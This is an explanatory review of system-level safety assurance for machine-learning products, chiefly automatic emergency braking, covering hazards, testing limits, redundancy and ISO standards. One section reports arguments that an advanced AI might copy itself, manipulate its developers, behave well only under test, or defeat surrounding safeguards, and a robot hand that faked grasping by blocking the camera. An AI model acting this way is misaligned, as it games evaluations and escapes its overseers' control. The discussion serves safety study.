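# System-level safety assurance for products that contain machine learning

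## What an AI-enabled product consists of, and the terms of safety engineering

An AI-enabled product combines at least one machine-learning model with hardware, other software and the people who operate it. Examples include driver-assistance systems in cars and medical devices that interpret scans. The model is the product's learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. System-level safety assurance means examining the whole product where it is used and setting out the evidence that it is acceptably safe. A dirty lens, a loose wire or a bad software update can make the product dangerous even when the model works as well as it did in the laboratory. Sometimes the model makes an error and the rest of the product prevents it from causing harm.

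A car's automatic emergency brake is a system small enough to follow from end to end. It detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver has not. About 90 percent of new light vehicles built in 2022 had one, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In that rule, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set a common performance standard from September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed delaying the standard to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency's tests had shown current systems struggling at high speeds and in low light.

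### From the camera to the wheel

Researchers long lacked an open system of this kind to study, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, which they describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. It has never controlled a real car, but its parts follow an established design.

It starts with two sensors, a forward-facing camera and a radar unit that measures the position and relative speed of objects ahead. NHTSA warned that even a fairly slow impact can push forward-looking sensors out of alignment, especially those behind the lower trim or the grille.

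Preprocessing then turns raw sensor output into what the learned component needs. SMIRK's software calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed, and passes on the latest camera image only if that time is under four seconds. At 70 km/h, the top speed SMIRK's design allows, the car covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The camera takes ten images a second, so the car moves about two metres between images. If a clogged buffer delivers an image half a second old, the model may detect the pedestrian correctly, but the car will have moved almost ten metres since the image was taken.

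The learned component is a neural network of a widely used type called YOLO. It draws boxes around likely pedestrians and gives each box a confidence score. Even a well-trained network can go wrong because of a fault in the computer that runs it. If one bit of the stored weights flips in memory, the car runs a different network from the one the engineers tested.

Tracking follows an object over time and predicts where it will go. SMIRK assumes that the car and the object both keep their present speed and direction. A child who stands at the kerb and then runs breaks that assumption, so the prediction can be wrong even when the detector has made no mistake. Using a sequence of images also lets the product tolerate some of the model's errors, since one missed image delays detection by two metres of travel rather than causing a death. Borg and colleagues therefore set a requirement for sequences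 as well as for single images: in 99 percent of runs of five images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one. This is stricter than their limit of 7 percent misses at close range. If a detector missed 7 percent of images independently of one another, about 4 percent of five-image runs would contain two or more misses, and the requirement allows only 1 percent. Real misses probably cluster, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one image is usually still there a tenth of a second later.

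The next step is planning, which means deciding whether to brake. In SMIRK, a detection must first pass an anomaly detector, which checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a hand-written rule engine, which rejects implausible detections such as a pedestrian in mid-air. These checks stop some of the model's errors, but they can also reject correct detections. For example, a rule about height that assumes flat roads might reject a real person standing at the top of a rise.

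Control turns the decision into a brake command. SMIRK always commands full braking, but the stopping distance depends on grip. The US rule prescribes a dry test surface with a peak friction coefficient of 1.02. An idealised stop from 70 km/h on that surface takes about 19 metres (speed squared, divided by twice the friction coefficient times gravity). With a third of the grip, it takes about 57 metres. If the controller brakes at the last moment that would work on a dry road, the car will hit the pedestrian on an icy one, even if the system detected the pedestrian much earlier.

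The actuator delivers the brake pressure at the wheel. Ford reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V488* that a dip and recovery in voltage could send a brief surge through its electronic brake booster, trip the booster's current monitor and shut down the motor. If this happens while a driver-assistance system is commanding the brakes, the car takes longer to stop. The recall covered 312,120 vehicles (NHTSA, 2025).

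The chain also depends on people. The American rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires a warning light when the system detects a malfunction, including a blocked sensor. A driver who ignores the light may have no emergency braking, even if the detector is good. The November proposal would add procedures for checking that the alert works, according to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Maintenance matters too. Borg and colleagues required training images taken from the camera's position on the car, so a garage that fits a taller suspension changes the model's input without changing the model. NHTSA has called a workshop for 10 December 2026 on how aftermarket modifications affect driver-assistance systems, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*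 (2026).

Software updates come last, and a Tesla recall shows how they can introduce faults. On 23 October 2021, Tesla released firmware that broke the communication between two on-board chips when a car woke from a mode in which one of them slept. The neural networks on that chip then ran less consistently. Tesla reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) that this produced negative speed readings for other vehicles, which could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking. The recall covered 11,704 cars. Customers complained the next morning, and Tesla began releasing a correction the day after that.

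### The vocabulary

A hazard is a state of the product that can lead to harm in some circumstances. It is necessary but not sufficient for an accident, as the textbook chapter *Safety* explains. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for their brake: it may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something that is not one, which they call ghost braking. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and car engineers also consider whether anyone can still avert the harm. Ghost braking was worse on that last criterion, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but has no chance to counteract a sudden full stop. Lowering the confidence threshold for braking reduces the number of missed pedestrians but increases ghost braking.

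The Tesla case also illustrates the terms fault, error and failure. A fault is a defect, here the one in the firmware. An error is the incorrect internal state that a fault produces, here a negative speed for another car. A failure is the resulting loss of the required service, here braking when the road ahead was clear. The fault had no effect in each car until the car woke from a mode that triggered it, and as far as Tesla knew, the failures caused no accidents.

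Engineers separate random hardware faults from systematic ones because the remedies differ. A random fault occurs in a sound part at an unpredictable time, although engineers can estimate a rate over many parts. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in design, manufacture or software and recurs whenever the same conditions do; Tesla's staff could reproduce theirs at will by the evening after the release. A spare chip helps against random faults, but a second copy of the same faulty firmware fails along with the original. Hardware can have systematic faults too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V823* covers a second brake-booster recall, in which a flaw in the manufacturing process for an integrated circuit could trigger a fail-safe mode and disable the booster.

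A detector's failure to see a person in an unusual coat does not fit well as either a random hardware error or a systematic error, because nothing has broken and nobody can point to the wrong line of code. ISO's specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), puts such cases in a separate class, "output insufficiencies", and treats all three classes as sources of unwanted behaviour by the vehicle.

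The standards for cars make a similar distinction. Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable. Functional safety standards also use integrity levels to grade how strict development must be. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, is freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. SMIRK's designers required it to recognise upright pedestrians only, so a person lying in the road is a SOTIF problem because the system could miss them without any malfunction. The steel plates that road crews lay over trenches can cause the opposite problem, triggering unnecessary braking even when all the sensors work. The US rule includes a test for this.

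Whether a function is good enough depends on where people use it. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a product is designed to work. SMIRK's covers only a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Real products have far wider domains, and they also need a way to detect when they have left them. If a learned component does the detecting, it will also make mistakes, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out.

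A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. It splits one large claim into smaller ones until each is small enough to support with a test result, an inspection or an analysis. The safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian recognition alone, limited to that tiny domain and to simulation, needed 34 documents, data sets and other items.

These terms all concern accidents, while security concerns deliberate attacks. SOTIF excludes such attacks but covers foreseeable misuse by ordinary users. The same weakness can matter for both accidents and attacks. A stray electrical fault might put a false brake command on a car's internal network once in many years, and an engineer can compare that rate with others. An attacker who has learned to send the command will send it when it does the most damage, so the low rate of accidental faults does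 not mean the risk from attack is low. Attackers can also target protective functions. If a brake switches itself off when its camera is blocked, an attacker can disable it by covering the camera.

### Methods aimed at the model alone

Much research on machine learning safety focuses on the learned component and leaves the rest of the product, such as the sensor, computer and braking logic, unchanged. In adversarial training, for example, developers alter training inputs to fool the model, then train it to answer them correctly. This makes the model more resistant to the kinds of alteration they chose, but according to the National Academies, the score on RobustBench, a standard test of such resistance, had not risen much above 70 percent.

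Certified robustness replaces a score with a proof that, for a model f and an input x, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is less than some ε. The proof applies only to a fixed measure of distance, and the changes caused by rain on a lens rarely stay within a limit on pixel changes. The proof also does not establish that f(x) is correct, so a model that misses a pedestrian in an image and in every slightly altered version of it would pass. The National Academies add that these methods do not scale to large networks.

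An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike the training data. SMIRK's uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and usually rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. Detection alone doesn't determine what the product should do after an alarm. In SMIRK, an alarm counts against braking. This helps prevent braking when no pedestrian is there, but if the unfamiliar object is a pedestrian in odd clothing, it can also keep the car from braking when it should.

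Benchmark testing, the most common method, counts a model's errors on a fixed set of labelled examples. The camera, its mounting, the timing and everything after the model's output stay as they were during data collection. The set can be narrow in other ways. For example, SMIRK's whole collection contained eight simulated human figures, and the final check of its detector used three that were absent from its training.

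Testing a complete car removes many of these limits but introduces others. Under the US rule, a real vehicle approaches a test mannequin, in daylight and in darkness, and must not touch it. The tests use a dry road, clean sensors and the original tyres, and none take place in rain or fog or while the malfunction light is on.

### Kinds of evidence

Every kind of evidence about these products has gaps of this sort, so it is important to know what each kind covers and what it cannot show.

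| Kind of evidence | What it examines | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Whether a conclusion about safety follows from its premises | How often anything happens |
| Standards | The work and documents a developer must produce | That a product made this way is safe |
| Failure analysis | A design, before anyone builds it | Causes that the analysts did not think of |
| Laboratory experiment | The response to faults or disturbances that researchers chose | How common those faults are in use |
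| Penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a product) | One version of a product, against one team | That no other way in exists |
| Service records | Problems that somebody noticed and reported | Problems that nobody noticed |
| Accident investigation | One event, in depth | How typical the event is |
| Interviews and surveys | What practitioners say they do and believe | How their products behave |

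## Arguments for and against judging safety at the level of the whole product

### Accidents without a broken part

The best-known case for examining whole products comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) distinguishes reliability from safety, which engineers often treat as the same property. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

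Checking each part separately is not sufficient, because parts that each meet their specification can still combine to cause harm. Suppose three teams build an emergency brake, and each is allowed a delay of 0.2 seconds: the first to deliver an image, the second to find a pedestrian in it, and the third to build up brake pressure. Every team can stay within its limit, yet at 70 km/h the car travels almost 12 metres before the brakes take effect. If nobody set a limit for the total, no test of a single part will reveal the problem. Leveson's column *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?* (2020), in Communications of the ACM, gives a real case. The software that tracked the Ariane 4 rocket's motion was safe in that rocket, but engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite.

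Reliability is not necessary for safety either. Thicker walls make a pressure tank less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage is worse. *Safety* points out that a relief valve can make a tank with thinner, less reliable walls safer. The same reasoning suggests that a product can be safe even though its model makes mistakes, and researchers have measured vehicles that tolerate some of a detector's errors.

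Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* also examines the loss of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. The ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper car deck at high spring tides, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. The assistant boatswain, who should have closed the bow doors, was asleep in his cabin. To keep to the schedule, the first officer had gone to the wheelhouse without checking the doors, and the captain could not see them from there and had no indicator light. The car deck had no dividers, which made loading easy but let the water run to one side when the ship turned. Leveson concludes that those responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable each decided reasonably on the information they had. That conclusion does not fit everyone involved, since the boatswain did fail to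 do his job. But a sister ship had once sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open and arrived without incident, so open doors alone do not explain the deaths.

Leveson's theory, the basis of the hazard analysis method STPA, treats accidents as failures of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, compares the state of a process with its goals and sends commands to an actuator, while sensors report back. When a controller's action causes an accident, the most common reason is that the controller had a wrong picture of the process. For example, a driver who does not see a pedestrian does not brake in time. In an AI-enabled car, much of that picture comes from the learned component, so Leveson's own theory implies that the model's accuracy matters a good deal.

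The evidence for the theory comes mostly from accident reports. Leveson writes that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents studied over 40 years came from a mistake in implementing requirements that were themselves correct, complete and safe. In a later column on certification in Communications of the ACM, Leveson and John Thomas (2023) quote Tony Hoare, a pioneer of mathematical proofs about software, in support. Hoare admitted in 1996 that large programs had nearly always failed because of poor analysis of requirements or poor management, and seldom because of the kind of problem such proofs address.

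This finding follows partly from how Leveson counts. After almost any accident, an investigator can name a requirement that would have prevented it. This is even easier with a learned component. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, so any failure to detect one can count as a gap in the requirements. Ordinary software faults also still reach the road, as Tesla's faulty firmware did in October 2021, although Tesla knew of no accidents from it.

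Leveson concedes that calculations based on component failures come close to a real safety assessment for relatively simple systems made entirely of hardware. Leveson and Thomas also leave open how engineers will make sure that an AI component does what the whole system requires of it, once they have worked out what that is. Analysing the rest of the car can't answer this question, because it is about the model.

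Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, took the argument about interactions further. He held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseeable ways and pass on disturbances quickly, and that extra safety devices make accidents more likely by adding complexity. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) recount one of the supporting cases in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. An anomaly detector that keeps a car from braking for a person in odd clothing causes the same kind of problem on a smaller scale.

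Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's point about redundancy but reply that designers can also remove a hazard or loosen the links between parts. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors with few and carefully limited handovers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies this debate to AI, sides with Leveson, provided that engineers derive each added control from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model. The paper lists as an open question whether Leveson's approach will be as useful for AI as it has been elsewhere.

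### What the model cannot see

Safety also depends on the surroundings in a way that reliability does not. Leveson, in *Safety-III*, compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but far more dangerous in the mall. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) on this dependence.

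Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A criminal asks a language model for an email telling somebody to open a link because a project deadline is close. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model has no access to, so the model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

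The essay is mostly about misuse and says that its argument applies less strongly to accidents. This is probably because a criminal can withhold context from the model on purpose, whereas a car maker wants the model to have it and can supply the speed or a map. Even so, the seriousness of an accidental error depends on things outside the model. For example, an emergency brake might receive ten images a second at 70 km/h and need 19 metres to stop on a dry road. If a pedestrian comes into view 60 metres ahead, the detector can miss about twenty images in a row and the car will still stop in time. On a road with a third of the grip, it can miss only one. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, it cannot miss any, even on a dry road, but a benchmark would count each missed image the same in all three cases.

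How a product is used also changes which protections matter. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers should limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

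In May 2024, Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a post in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law. O'Keefe agreed with several of their points and accepted that some interventions belong at the level of the system or its use. But the post argues that the model itself is sometimes the best place to intervene, and that blanket statements excluding either level are unhelpful.

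Narayanan and Kapoor had already granted part of this, writing that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that developers should train models to refuse it. They had first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They still called refusing all nude images a worthwhile trade-off. This brings the two sides close together, because the choice of level now depends on how many harmless requests a refusal would block and how much users would lose as a result. They would lose fairly little if a model refused all nude images, but refusing to write any emails would make it useless for much ordinary work.

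O'Keefe's position is at least as strong for physical products. Suppose a detector almost never recognises people in wheelchairs. Tracking can compensate when the detector misses a person in one or two images, but it cannot follow a person the detector never finds. This failure is unacceptable on any road and at any speed, and the direct remedy is to retrain the detector. Retraining also helps every product that uses the improved detector, whereas a safeguard built around the model helps only the product that contains it.

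### How much a clean test can prove

The third argument for the system-level view starts from a limit on testing. If a component fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, since any larger p would make it smaller still. For small p the chance is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no more than about one in 1,000. To claim one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure.

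McDermid and colleagues note that traditional safety engineering may set targets of one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, or lower. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets the hourly target would take about three million hours of driving without an unsafe failure. That is 342 years of continuous driving for one car, or 125 days for a fleet of a thousand. If one failure occurred in that time, the total required would rise to about 4.7 million hours, and the fleet would have to drive for another 73 days without a second failure.

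Testing a detector on stored images is much faster than testing the whole product. At ten images a second, one camera collects three million images in 83 hours. But consecutive images are almost identical, so they provide far fewer than three million independent trials. The bound on the failure rate also assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use and that somebody notices every failure. After retraining the model, engineers need a new count unless they can show that the old results still apply.

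The bound is a reason to design products whose safety does not depend on proving that one component almost never fails. It does not favor testing the product over testing the model, because the same arithmetic applies to complete vehicles, and each vehicle trial costs more.

Leveson would go further and stop relying on such numbers. In the 2020 column, Leveson dismisses probabilistic estimates of safety because virtually every accident she examined involved a system whose risk assessment had shown that the accident would not happen. But accident reports alone cannot show how often such assessments are wrong, because they leave out the systems whose assessments were right. Leveson also warns that a period without losses changes only people's perception of the risk, and that the resulting overconfidence can increase the risk itself. Engineers can learn something from such a period about the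 conditions it covered, but very little about other conditions.

### When two channels fail together

Redundancy is one way around the limit. A car might have two channels, each with its own camera and detector, and brake if either detects a pedestrian. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in a million demands. Showing that each channel meets the one-in-1,000 rate takes only about 3,000 trials without a failure.

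This result depends heavily on the two channels failing independently. Suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. These shared failures occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 50 in a million demands. The remaining failures coincide by chance at a rate of (0.95 × 0.001)², or slightly less than one in a million. In total, the two channels fail together about 51 times in a million demands, roughly fifty times the rate calculated by simple multiplication.

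| Share of each channel's failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

Proving that the shared part is small brings back the original difficulty. To show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of failures are shared, engineers would need to observe about 3,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared. If the channel fails once per 1,000 demands, that takes about three million demands.

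Shared causes can be physical, such as flooding or loss of cooling. McDermid and colleagues give these as examples of common-cause failure, where one underlying problem affects several parts at nearly the same time. They distinguish it from common-mode failure, where parts fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they run the same software design. In a car, both detectors may face the same low sun. Both also depend on the same brakes, so a voltage dip of the kind Ford reported would lengthen the stop whichever detector saw the pedestrian.

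Two models can fail for the same reasons even when different teams built them. If both teams trained on public images that include few people on crutches at night, both models are likely to miss such people. If the labellers skipped pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars, both models will have learned to ignore such pedestrians. Using a different network design does not supply the missing examples. McDermid and colleagues therefore expect two "different" models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, if not the same failure modes.

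Measurements support this but do not establish the 5 percent figure. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), who work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, used real-world data to simulate three situations in which models err together. The correlations were pervasive, and the combined risk was greatest when models shared similar algorithms, training data or an underlying general-purpose model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that higher accuracy alone produces. Harder questions explained little of the trend. These results show that better models need not be more independent, but the tests used questions rather than road scenes, so they do not measure how often two pedestrian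 detectors miss the same person.

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a measure of how often at least one of several object detectors is right. For each image, the method finds the proportion of inferences that every detector gets wrong. It averages that proportion over the test images and subtracts the result from one. The score is the best the combined product can achieve, because the product still has to select the right detector when they disagree.

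Correlation between errors can even help, depending on which type of error matters. A car that brakes when either detection channel reports a pedestrian misses one only if both channels do, so correlated misses make it more likely to miss a pedestrian. But the car also brakes unnecessarily if either channel raises a false alarm. If each channel raises a false alarm on one image in 1,000, the car brakes unnecessarily on almost two images in 1,000 when the false alarms are independent, and on only one when they always coincide. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that, compared with independent errors, a broad class of positively related errors makes system failure more likely when all parts must fail, and less likely when any single failure is enough. Engineers therefore need to know how the product combines the outputs before they can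 tell whether correlated errors are dangerous.

### Harm before release

All of this assumes that the danger begins when people use the product. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, objects that advanced AI could be dangerous earlier. In the approach Korzekwa criticises, a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. A faulty brake line threatens the public only once the car is on the road, but a sufficiently capable AI might copy itself to other computers or manipulate its developers before anyone has approved it for release.

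Korzekwa also doubts that a final evaluation can be trusted. In an experiment OpenAI reported, people judged a simulated robot hand by watching it on camera. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. A system with aims of its own would have a reason to behave well during tests.

The first objection has little force for a pedestrian detector, which can only output boxes and scores. Developing one can still hurt people, for example when engineers test it on public roads, but established engineering methods can cover a test drive as well as a finished car. The second objection applies to ordinary products too, since any training process can produce a model that scores well without doing the task. Korzekwa and Leveson disagree less on this point than they seem to, because Leveson and Thomas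 also reject assurance after the fact and want engineers to design for safety from the start. Leveson's theory also counts managers and regulators as part of the system, and a system defined that broadly can include the laboratory where developers train the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies the same lessons to the debate about advanced AI.

Korzekwa concedes that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside others, especially early on. Critics of model-level testing should concede in turn that nobody has shown that a wider analysis can contain an AI that is trying to escape it. If a model can defeat the safeguards around it, its own behaviour becomes the central safety question.

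### One model in many products

A rule that leaves safety entirely to the maker of the final product also gives the job to a company that lacks much of the necessary information. For example, the maker of a navigation system for ships might adapt a general-purpose language model to plan voyages. The maker knows the ship and its routes but usually cannot inspect the model's training data or find out why it gives a particular answer. The model's supplier knows more about the model but cannot foresee every ship, hospital or factory that will use it.

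The automotive functional safety standard ISO 26262 allows a supplier to analyse a part whose final use is unknown, as a "safety element out of context". A member of McDermid's team advised on such an analysis for a flat electric motor. Some cars might have one motor for each wheel, and others a single motor on the rear axle. Covering all the possible arrangements was more complicated than analysing one car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so its supplier cannot complete the safety analysis alone either.

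McDermid and colleagues propose that suppliers tell product makers about general kinds of deviation, which the makers would then examine in context. A supplier might report that a model becomes less accurate when conditions differ from its training data. The maker of a self-driving car would then ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to matter. The team calls the idea speculative and admits that manual analysis cannot keep up with the scale and pace of general-purpose AI.

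A shared model also creates a common cause of failure that no single maker can see. Two companies may each have a sound backup plan that relies on the other's service, without knowing that both services run on the same model. McDermid and colleagues ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport went wrong in the same way at the same time. They point out that Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with risks beyond shipping. They suggest that national AI regulators watch for failures that cross industries, while the existing agencies continue to judge each product where it is used.

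## How functional safety standards treat a learned component

Makers and regulators judge much of this work against standards, and the two central ones predate the spread of machine learning in products. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic safety systems across industry. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Under both, the harm a product could do determines how strictly engineers must build each part.

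### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers applying ISO 26262 to an automatic emergency brake first use a failure analysis method to list the hazards, such as a sudden full stop on a clear road. They then rate each hazard in a particular driving situation for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure is the probability of being in that situation and runs from E1 to E4. Controllability runs from C0 (people can generally avert the harm) to C3 (they can barely avert it or cannot avert it at all).

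Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to the strictest, D. Low combinations get no ASIL and are labelled QM, for quality management, meaning the company's ordinary quality procedures are enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) includes the full table. For ratings of 1 or more, the table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. A full stop on a busy motorway might rate S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D. The same stop at low speed in a car park might rate S1, E4 and C2, which is ASIL A. A one-point difference in any rating can change the level, so two careful teams can grade the same brake differently.

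The engineers then turn the hazard into a safety goal, for example that the car must not brake fully unless a collision is imminent. The system requirements inherit the goal's ASIL, as do the hardware and software requirements derived from them. Engineers may split a requirement with a strict ASIL between two parts that each meet a lower one, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent. The value of two detection channels depends on the same condition.

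The standards set numerical limits for random hardware failures. ISO 26262 limits violations of an ASIL D safety goal from such failures to less than one per 100 million hours of operation, and violations of an ASIL B or C goal to less than one per 10 million. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times as demanding as the one below. Engineers check a controller against these limits by calculation, not by testing it for 100 million hours. They take the known failure rates of its parts and work out which failures the design would catch. Suppose a brake controller develops a dangerous fault once in a million hours. If its self-checks catch 99 percent of these faults, one per 100 million hours gets through, which is the ASIL D limit.

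Software does not wear out, so neither standard gives it a target of this kind. Instead, they prescribe reviews, limits on how programmers may write code, links from each piece of code to a requirement, and tests that exercise every branch. These methods become stricter as the level rises. Verification then repeats at each stage, from single software units to the complete vehicle. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of a technical report known as TR 5469, traces this approach to the arrival of programmable systems, when functional safety shifted its attention from mostly random hardware failures to mistakes in design.

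### Where a learned component breaks the chain

Verification compares a product with its specification, and a learned component doesn't have a complete one. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem formally. Developers have examples that pair an input x with a correct output y, and they assume these come from an unknown function y = f(x). Training produces a function h that approximates f. If developers could write f down, they would have little need for training. The examples stand in for the specification, so testing h on similar examples can show whether it agrees with the labels, but can't reveal that the examples omit a particular kind of pedestrian.

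The rules for code are also much less useful for a learned component. In a typical detector, processing one image runs nearly all the code, which mainly multiplies and adds numbers. A tester could therefore reach close to full branch coverage with a single photograph and learn almost nothing about how well the detector finds people in the dark. A reviewer can read the code, but the detector's behaviour depends on millions of trained weights, and no individual weight can be traced to a requirement.

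Output insufficiencies, errors that occur although nothing is broken, are the hardest to fit into functional safety standards. They resemble systematic failures because they recur with the same input, and IEC 61508 assumes that engineers can remove the cause of a systematic failure by changing the design. Engineers can retrain a network, but this also changes its response to other images, so they have to repeat the verification. Nor could they approve a detector by applying the targets for hardware failures. At ten images a second, a detector that misses an object in 5 percent of images makes 1,800 errors for every hour that such objects are in view. Tracking compensates for most of these errors, so the figure is not comparable with a hardware target of one failure in 100 million hours.

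According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards did not cover AI in 2023, and some forbade it. These standards still suit much of the product, including the computer, the software that runs the model and everything after the model's output.

### Functions that work as built

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses part of the gap. Engineers look for insufficiencies in a function and for the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun shining into a camera. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can test the known hazardous scenarios one by one, but can reduce the number of unknown ones only by searching for them through long drives, simulation and reports from the road.

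Someone must then decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles the standard allows for this decision. One is that the new function should be at least as good as what it replaces, and another is that its benefits should outweigh the risks it introduces. Engineers turn the chosen principle into numerical targets for road and simulation tests.

The same team, from the chip maker Qualcomm, used a hands-off driving feature to argue that a component rated QM can still create a hazard. The driver remains responsible throughout, and the feature is meant only for motorways. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, and its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The team rated the case S2, E2 and C2, which adds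 up to 6 and gives QM, with the explanation that the driver is responsible for activating the feature safely. Under SOTIF, however, any hazard with severity and controllability above zero calls for a closer look at the remaining risk, however rare the situation.

The example shows a gap between the two procedures but not how large the danger is, because the team assumed for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk was too high. The QM rating is also easy to change within ISO 26262 itself. Raising controllability from C2 to C3 would make the hazard ASIL A, and a driver with both hands in their lap, who is badly placed to correct a sudden swerve, could justify that change. Raising exposure to E3, for a country where many ordinary roads run beside motorways, would also make it ASIL A. A team that rated the feature more cautiously would have caught the problem without SOTIF.

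The team also had difficulty writing requirements for the perception software. Under one proposed requirement, at least 99 percent of classifications must be correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. The software is to produce at least five confidence scores a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, so 99 percent accuracy would allow 1,800 wrong ones. The two limits are compatible only if engineers count a long run of errors as a single event, and the requirement doesn't specify whether they should.

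### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both car standards to AI. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full international standard. It also covers some products that SOTIF does not, and ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance but does not need to interpret the road. The older standards still cover hazard analysis, so ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system.

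ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover different parts of the same product. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model comes under ISO/PAS 8800, while ordinary code that prepares the data stays under ISO 26262, even if it is part of the AI system. Faults in the chip that runs the model also stay under ISO 26262. An error between the code and the model, such as images arriving in a format the model was not trained on, can therefore belong to two teams with two sets of documents.

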